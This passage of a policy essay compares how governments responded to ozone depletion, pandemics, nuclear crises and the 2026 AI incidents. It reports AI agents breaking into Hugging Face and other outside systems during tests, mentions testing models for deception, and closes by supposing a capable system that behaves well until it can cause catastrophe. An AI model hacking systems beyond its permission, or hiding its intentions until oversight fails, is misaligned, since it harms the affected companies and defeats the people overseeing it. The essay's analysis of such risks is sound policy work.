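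European governments had the same scientific evidence but mostly settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned a lot from exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to the manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries. As late as 1987, the European Community was urging other countries to "wait and learn". The evidence alone therefore cannot explain the American ban. Public attention and what each country's industry stood to lose explain the difference better.

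American policy stalled too, after President Reagan's election in 1980. Then in 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. Sunstein thinks this vivid "hole" changed the politics, though a detailed international review of the science in 1986 may have mattered as much. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later denied that the hole had influenced the talks, because scientists had not yet established its cause. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. They gave poorer countries ten more years before cuts began and included trade sanctions against countries that did not comply. Three years later they agreed to phase out CFCs.

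The Montreal Protocol is therefore a less clear example of governments acting without a warning than people often suppose. The 1978 ban is a clearer example, because Congress and the EPA acted on a theory.

### Why the United States could afford to act alone

Sunstein argues that the United States pushed for the treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would pay. The table gives the EPA's estimates at the time, with money in 1985 dollars.

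| | No controls | US acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the US | – | 1,373 billion | 3,575 billion |
| Cost to the US | – | 21 billion | 21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone, the United States would have gained 65 dollars for each dollar spent. Much of the benefit lay far in the future, since the EPA counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and used a low discount rate. But even discounted by a further 4 percent a year over 50 years, the benefit is still about 193 billion dollars, nine times the cost. The United States therefore had good reason to limit its own emissions whatever other countries did. It still needed the treaty, because otherwise other countries' emissions would eventually have destroyed nearly as much ozone anyway.

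The estimates also mattered inside the government, where Reagan's budget office was sceptical of strict controls and the EPA favoured them. An analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute in the EPA's favour. Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States rejected when prominent studies found that it would cost the country more than it gained. The lawyer Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, objects that the comparison plays down the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. It is reasonable to doubt the exact figures, but a treaty with an estimated return of 170 to 1 would look worthwhile even if the estimate were badly wrong.

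A country acting alone could also justify spending on AI safety, but that depends on assumptions about what the spending would achieve, whereas the EPA could estimate how much ozone a 50 percent cut would save.

### Companies with something else to sell

The treaty's costs were concentrated on a few manufacturers, which should have made it hard to pass, and for years they did resist. In 1986, however, DuPont endorsed an international limit. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear, but DuPont had made progress with substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and American companies expected to do better than foreign ones in the market for replacements. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to join.

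Suppose a company earns 50 million dollars a year from CFCs. It could earn 80 million from a substitute if nobody sold CFCs, but only 20 million if foreign rivals still did. The company would oppose a ban at home and support a worldwide one.

The 1978 ban had already given American companies less to lose and more reason to look for substitutes, so regulation helped create the cheap remedy that later made a treaty easier to reach. Something similar could happen with AI if companies that sell audits or safety tools came to profit from rules requiring them. AI developers differ from DuPont, however, because none of them has a safe substitute for frontier AI to sell.

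### Conditions for acting in advance

The two cases suggest five conditions that help governments act early: scientific agreement, a measurable hazard, few opponents, a cheap remedy and an agency responsible for the problem.

Measurement matters for cooperation as well as for persuasion. In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (2016), the economist Scott Barrett uses game theory to ask when countries will fail to prevent a disaster even though they all want to and could. One reason may be that they do not know how much effort is needed. In Barrett's earlier experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, groups that knew this usually avoided a shared loss, while groups that did not almost always failed.

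Suppose ten countries will each lose 100 unless their combined effort reaches some threshold, and each unit of effort costs 1. If everybody knows that the threshold is 50 and the other nine countries have provided 45, the tenth will gladly pay 5 to avoid losing 100. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 200, with equal probability. One more unit lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 200:

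gain to the country that pays: 100 / 200 = 0.5

gain to all ten countries: 10 × 0.5 = 5

Each country would spend 1 to gain 0.5, so none does, although together they would gain five times the cost. Efforts to prevent loss of control over AI look more like this version, because nobody knows how much caution is enough.

| Condition | Asteroids | Ozone, by 1987 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
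| Agreed science | Yes, for orbits | Largely, after the 1986 review | For hacking ability, but not for extinction |
| Measurable hazard | Size and path of each object | Ozone levels and CFC output | Particular abilities, but not the overall risk |
| Few opponents | Yes, though rivals for funds inside NASA | European producers, but no longer DuPont | No, much of the industry resists strict rules |
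| Cheap remedy | About 1 dollar per American in 2026 | 21 billion dollars for the US | Yes for reporting and DNA screening, disputed for licensing |
| Responsible agency | NASA, with few staff | EPA, with legal powers since 1977 | European Commission, but no US agency with power to require tests |

AI meets the conditions for early action least well when the feared event is extinction and the proposed remedy is to limit development. Mandatory DNA screening meets most of them and has still stalled. No agency has a lasting legal duty to complete it, and the asteroid search shows that such a duty also needs staff and money. In 2022 Congress ordered NASA to report every year until it reaches the 90 percent goal, which at least makes neglect harder to hide. Congress could add the same requirement for DNA screening at almost no cost.

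The list of conditions is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from two cases chosen because they succeeded. Suppose 60 percent of threats had some feature that made no difference to whether governments acted. Two successes picked at random would both have it 36 percent of the time (0.6²), and out of five such features they would share about two. The contrast between America and Europe in the 1970s is better evidence, since the science was the same and the policies differed. So is the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States expected to be expensive and refused to ratify, although it had capable agencies and measurable emissions. A proper test would list the threats that scientists were warning about in a year such as 1975, including those that came to nothing, and count how often governments acted when each condition was present and when it was absent.

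## Do shocks end inaction? Pandemics, nuclear weapons and the AI incidents of 2026

Asteroids and the ozone layer were favourable cases for early action, with fairly good science and affordable remedies. People who doubt that governments will act as early on AI often hope for a "warning shot", an incident that frightens governments without doing lasting damage. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, write that the large political changes some countries need typically come only after a catastrophe, though they urge leaders not to wait for one. AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 that could serve as warnings, and pandemics and nuclear weapons provide a much longer record of how frightened governments act.

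### How long attention lasts

The economist Anthony Downs expected public alarm to fade before it achieved much. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Some experts are alarmed about a problem, but the public hardly notices it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which also believes that a solution is close.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the problem.
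4. People grow discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored, and another problem takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies created to deal with it usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and was no longer exciting. His example of an institution that survives the cycle was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up to fight poverty. Congress replaced it within three years of his article and closed the replacement in 1981, though some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for young children, continued elsewhere.

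*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. Where a comparison was possible, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, so government did not go back to ignoring those subjects. That average partly reflects new threats. Defence had 13 changes in the 1930s, 250 in the 1940s and 81 in the 1950s, by which time the Cold War had followed the Second World War. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that reorganising an agency can leave its work unchanged.

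The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that alarm is not enough to change policy. He described three streams that run independently: problems, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning who holds power, what interest groups want and how officials read the national mood. Policy changes when someone brings all three together during a short window of opportunity. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this theory to an older idea that organisations are full of solutions not yet matched to problems. Kingdon also introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the agenda.

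In *After Disaster*, Birkland defined the term "focusing event" more precisely by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A potential focusing event is sudden and rare, causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much an event will change. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) says that the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings get attention but seldom produce laws, because campaigners fill the debate with competing explanations. It also cites research in which repeated events opened a window for policy change but single events rarely did.

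| Theory | What should follow a shock |
|---|---|
| Downs | A surge of attention that fades as the costs become clear, leaving some new agencies behind |
| Kingdon | A new policy only if a proposal is ready and the people in power want it |
| Birkland | Lasting change after some events and none after others, with better chances after a series |

Interest in AI safety had already risen and fallen once before 2026. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, contrasts the first international summit (2023) with the Paris summit of early 2025, where Vice President Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety". Whittlestone suggests that an incident might revive interest and that advocates should have rules drafted for that moment, advice that also follows from Kingdon's theory.

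### Pandemics and the money that followed

Health experts call the usual response to pandemics "panic and neglect", and American spending has largely followed this pattern. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the federal government gave states and cities about 940 million dollars in 2002 to prepare for health emergencies. By 2020 the programme paid 675 million, about half the 2002 amount after inflation. Worldwide, foreign aid for pandemic preparedness was about 374 million dollars in 2019, less than 1 percent of all health aid.

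But panic sometimes came before a pandemic. In 2005 bird flu alarmed officials in Washington, although DeLeo and colleagues note that the outbreak never infected more than 120 people in a year. President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress approved about $6.1 billion. A small number of deaths abroad and a familiar disease that people could picture were enough to prompt this large precaution.

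COVID-19 then produced far more spending, mostly on relief. DeLeo and colleagues examined the eleven pandemic laws Congress passed between March and August 2020, including an $8.3 billion health package and a $2 trillion economic one. All eleven dealt with the effects of the virus, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief but not preparation would explain this, but so would the emergency, because the virus was still spreading when the study ended.

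The plans for prevention came a year later. Governments and international bodies asked for large sums and got little of them.

| Plan | Sum sought | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| White House plan, September 2021 | 65.3 billion dollars over 7 to 10 years | Congress did not fund the plan as a whole |
| President's budget, March 2022 | About 82 billion dollars over 5 years | Congress did not approve it |
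| World Bank and WHO estimate, 2022 | 10.5 billion dollars a year in additional international money | A new Pandemic Fund raised about 2 billion dollars from its first donors |

The Pandemic Fund's 2 billion dollars would cover about ten weeks of the estimated annual funding gap. The budget of the American programme for states and cities rose from 675 million dollars in 2020 to 735 million in 2023, but fell after inflation.

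It is hard to defend this on cost. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the pandemic's cost to the United States at about 16 trillion dollars, counting deaths as well as lost output. If the chance of another such pandemic is 2 percent a year:

16 trillion × 0.02 = 320 billion dollars of expected loss a year

The White House plan would have cost 6.5 billion dollars a year for ten years, so reducing the expected loss by about 2 percent would have covered its cost. Congress had just lived through the disaster, so neither a failure of imagination nor disbelief in the danger explains its refusal very well. By 2022 many voters and politicians were tired of the subject, as Downs would have predicted.

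Negotiators took longer still, and the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a Pandemic Agreement only in May 2025. The agreement left the hardest question to an annex meant to guarantee that countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive part of the resulting vaccines and drugs in return. The Assembly set a target of May 2026 for the annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so it still binds nobody nearly seven years after the first cases. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. A more modest reform, amended health regulations that let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", took effect in September 2025 for the countries that accepted it.

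"Panic and neglect" describes the funding well, but some institutions outlasted the attention that created them. In 2006, after the bird flu scare, Congress set up BARDA, an agency that develops vaccines and drugs for emergencies, and fourteen years later it helped pay for the COVID-19 vaccines. BARDA is better evidence for Downs's fifth stage than his own example. The White House pandemic office that Congress created in December 2022 has done worse, since the next administration left it with almost no staff.

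The other effect was a backlash. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers by September 2021. In August 2025 the federal health department cancelled 22 of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly 500 million dollars, although the most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines were based on mRNA. People who had lived through the same pandemic disagreed about whether the virus or the government's response had done more harm, and some of the policies they demanded left the country less prepared.

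The US health department first published guidance on DNA screening for DNA makers in 2010, and both that version and the 2023 revision, issued after the pandemic, were voluntary. A stricter 2024 framework for federally funded scientists was just taking effect when President Trump ordered officials to revise it in May 2025. His order was mainly about risky virus research, which the administration suspects started COVID-19. Anger about that pandemic therefore helped to delay one of the cheapest precautions against another. Britain's 2024 guidance is also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed rules that would make screening compulsory, but they still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

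### The missile crisis and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis is probably the best-known case of a near-disaster that made governments more careful. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, and in August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

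The direct line addressed a problem that the crisis had exposed. One of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages had taken about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. American officials had already been recommending better communications, but the crisis made the need obvious to both leaders. The remedy was also cheap, and neither side had to give anything up.

The case for crediting the crisis with the test ban is weaker. Fear of radioactive fallout had put testing on the agenda in the 1950s, and negotiations had begun in 1958. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain had offered a draft treaty banning all tests except those underground, and the Soviet Union had turned it down. After the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev were keener to reach an agreement, but they could not settle how many inspections a complete ban would require.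 The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets would accept three. The negotiators therefore returned to the partial ban, which each side could check from a distance, and finished the text in under two weeks.

Fear seems to have made the leaders willing to sign a treaty that diplomats had spent years working on. But fear did not settle the dispute over inspections, so underground testing continued. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

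Public attention then fell sharply. In polls cited by the historian Paul Boyer, the share of Americans who called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem went from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1964. The treaty had ended most of the fallout, so people had some reason to worry less, but the Soviet arsenal kept growing for another two decades. This fits Murray Edelman's theory of symbolic politics unusually well, because the treaty's partial success reassured people about a danger it had hardly reduced.

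### The freeze movement

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened and both were adding missiles. An American campaign asked both countries to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, one of the largest demonstrations in American history. In polls over the next two years, typically more than 70 percent of Americans favoured a freeze, and in November 1982 voters approved it in eight of the nine states that held referendums.

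The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected one that autumn. A year later President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The freeze referendums, like the data-centre votes of 2026, had let people vote on one concern alone.

Defenders of the freeze movement say it pushed Reagan towards negotiation. His tone did soften in January 1984, an election year, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated 2,692 missiles. Reagan had first proposed scrapping that class of missiles in November 1981, during large protests in Europe, but Moscow refused. Between 1981 and 1987, it was mostly the Soviet leadership that changed. By the time the treaty was ready, the freeze campaign had lost most of its momentum. The protests may well have helped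 prompt the proposal, but they can't explain why Moscow accepted it six years later. Reagan's supporters credit his arms build-up instead, but the change of Soviet leadership makes that equally hard to prove.

The deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals came after the public had largely stopped worrying about nuclear war. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, when hardly any Americans still named nuclear war as the country's main problem. Washington and Moscow both wanted smaller arsenals, so they could agree on cuts without pressure from frightened voters.

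The same quiet made it easy to let agreements lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Renewed fear of nuclear war had not saved it either. In October 2022, during the war in Ukraine, President Biden said the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was at its highest since the missile crisis, and four months later Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. A scare had brought the two governments together in 1963, but the 2022 scare came from a war in which they were on opposite sides.

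### The sequence of events in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By September other developers had disclosed that their models had also entered real outside systems during tests. No AI incident that year was comparable to the Cuban missile crisis.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
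|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds its Mythos model from general release |
| 21 May | President Trump puts off signing an order on AI |
| 2 June | Trump signs a narrower order on voluntary review |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| By 23 July | House members unveil a "kill switch" bill |
| July to September | Other developers disclose break-ins |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
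| 10 September | Two senators demand information from OpenAI |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| Early December | Congress has three strong safety bills before it |

The break-in at Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition better than COVID-19 did. It was sudden and unusual, it suggested that worse incidents were possible, it happened to one company, and most officials learned of it when the public did. It also did little visible lasting damage, so its importance depended on how people interpreted it.

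The June order came before the break-ins, so it cannot have been a response to them. According to Cameron, the release of Mythos had partly inspired an earlier draft. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but changed his mind, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* mentions concerns that the draft could make the country less competitive. Evidence of what a model could do was enough to get officials drafting even though nobody had been harmed, but the order was weakened within two weeks.

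### What the break-ins changed in Congress

The clearest responses to the break-ins came from individual members of Congress. The House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents it as following the "unprecedented" incident. On 10 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen cited it when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

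Hawley then chaired the hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, told senators, "These are our warning shots". Hobbhahn recommended independent testing throughout a model's development. The Democrat Andy Kim worried that companies might never report many such incidents, which is an argument for compulsory reporting. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, and by the next day he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

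These politicians named the incident as their reason, and the liability bill closely matches what had happened. But a politician who already wanted a law will naturally cite the latest scandal. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their own bill on testing AI models in September 2025, ten months before the disclosure. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The break-in led to an investigation and a well-attended hearing, but there is less sign that it changed his opponents' minds.

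The hearing suggests as much, because senators made arguments they could have made before July. The Republican Joni Ernst favoured better safeguards but argued that China would not pause if America did, and the Democrat Gary Peters thought policymakers were stuck between the two dangers. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents run loose.

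Other events in September also make it hard to isolate the effect of the break-ins. Two days before the senators wrote to OpenAI, Coxon, who had worked there and at Anthropic, said he was resigning because both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. ABC News described lawmakers as responding to both him and the break-in, while Business Standard's headline was *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI was itself asking for mandatory national safety rules, and the heads of leading companies were about to call for a slowdown. The break-ins may have partly caused the resignation and the slowdown call, in which case they also influenced Congress indirectly.

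A count of worried politicians alone would not show whether the break-ins had an effect, because the number was already rising. If Charbel's count of 39 members of Congress in mid-2026 had kept growing at the pace he describes, it would have reached about 78 by early December without any break-ins. At the slower average rate since 2023, it would have reached about 51. A total of 70 would therefore look like a large effect compared with the slower rate, but like no effect compared with the faster one.

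### The White House and the December bills

The Super Intelligence Force is less clearly a response to the incidents. In the announcement quoted by Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said its purpose was to keep America ahead in the technology, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Its charter tells it to plan for AI-enabled threats, but also to prevent "overregulation and regulatory capture", according to Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. Within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, it must report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. The part about breaches looks like a response to the summer's events, but the administration could have ordered the rest simply because it wanted one body in charge of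 AI.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and rejected the slowdown that Anthropic's head had proposed. Vance was also due to serve on the task force. The administration had gone from dismissing AI safety to setting up a task force on it, but its preference for speed had hardly changed.

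The break-ins helped bring about the December bills, but the election probably mattered more. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, as Hashim and colleagues explain, and that clause seems unlikely without the summer's incidents. The FRONTIER Act, however, began as part of a draft that was public before OpenAI's disclosure. Democrats had also just won control of Congress, and both parties were starting to think about AI as an issue for the 2028 presidential election. The angriest hearings that week were about whether the chip maker Nvidia had let its products reach China. Members of Congress had found a newer AI scandal within five months of the Hugging Face disclosure, roughly as Downs would have expected.

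### When a shock brings the wrong measures

Governments tend to guard against the disaster they have just had, which can leave them less prepared for others. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* page summarises a 2008 study by Birkland and a colleague of why the American government handled Hurricane Katrina so badly in 2005. They blamed much of this on the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which had shifted attention and capacity from natural disasters to terrorism. The attacks did lead to major changes in aviation security, which better protected the country against another attack of that kind.

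Something similar could happen with AI. The 2026 incidents involved hacking, and the June order's review and the Hawley–Murphy bill are both about hacking too. None of this gives anyone a new reason to finish the DNA screening rule. Liability is a good remedy for break-ins, where a company can pay for the harm, but it does little to deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, which is Wiener's point about underdeterrence. An incident that shows how powerful AI has become may also persuade officials such as Clayton that their country must have it first.

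A minor incident can also reassure people. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learned of a near miss often made riskier choices, because they took the good outcome as evidence that the danger was small. A senator who hears that AI agents broke into a company without serious consequences could reasonably feel more worried or less.

Timing is a further difficulty. Suppose public attention to the break-ins halves every three months after July 2026, which is an invented rate. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, about 6 percent of the original attention would remain. When most of its provisions took effect 18 months later, there would be about 0.1 percent:

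0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Officials would then be writing rules and asking for staff while hardly anyone was paying attention, as NASA was after Congress set its asteroid goal in 2005. New incidents would slow the decline in attention, and Birkland's work suggests that repeated events achieve more than a single one. But a law that sets duties, deadlines and funding at the start depends much less on new incidents.

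The claim that a warning shot will end inaction is therefore only partly right. Shocks have usually drawn attention and have fairly often revived proposals that were already waiting, such as the partial test ban. They have rarely led governments to fund prevention, even after a pandemic that killed more than a million Americans, and they have done little to settle disagreements about inspections or China. By December, the break-ins of 2026 had led to investigations, hearings and bills, but no federal law.

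Relying on a warning also assumes that one will come in time. If small AI disasters were ten times as common as catastrophic ones, there would still be a 1 in 11 chance that the first disaster was catastrophic. The odds would be worse if the danger came from a system capable enough to behave well until it could cause a catastrophe, because there might be no small disasters beforehand.
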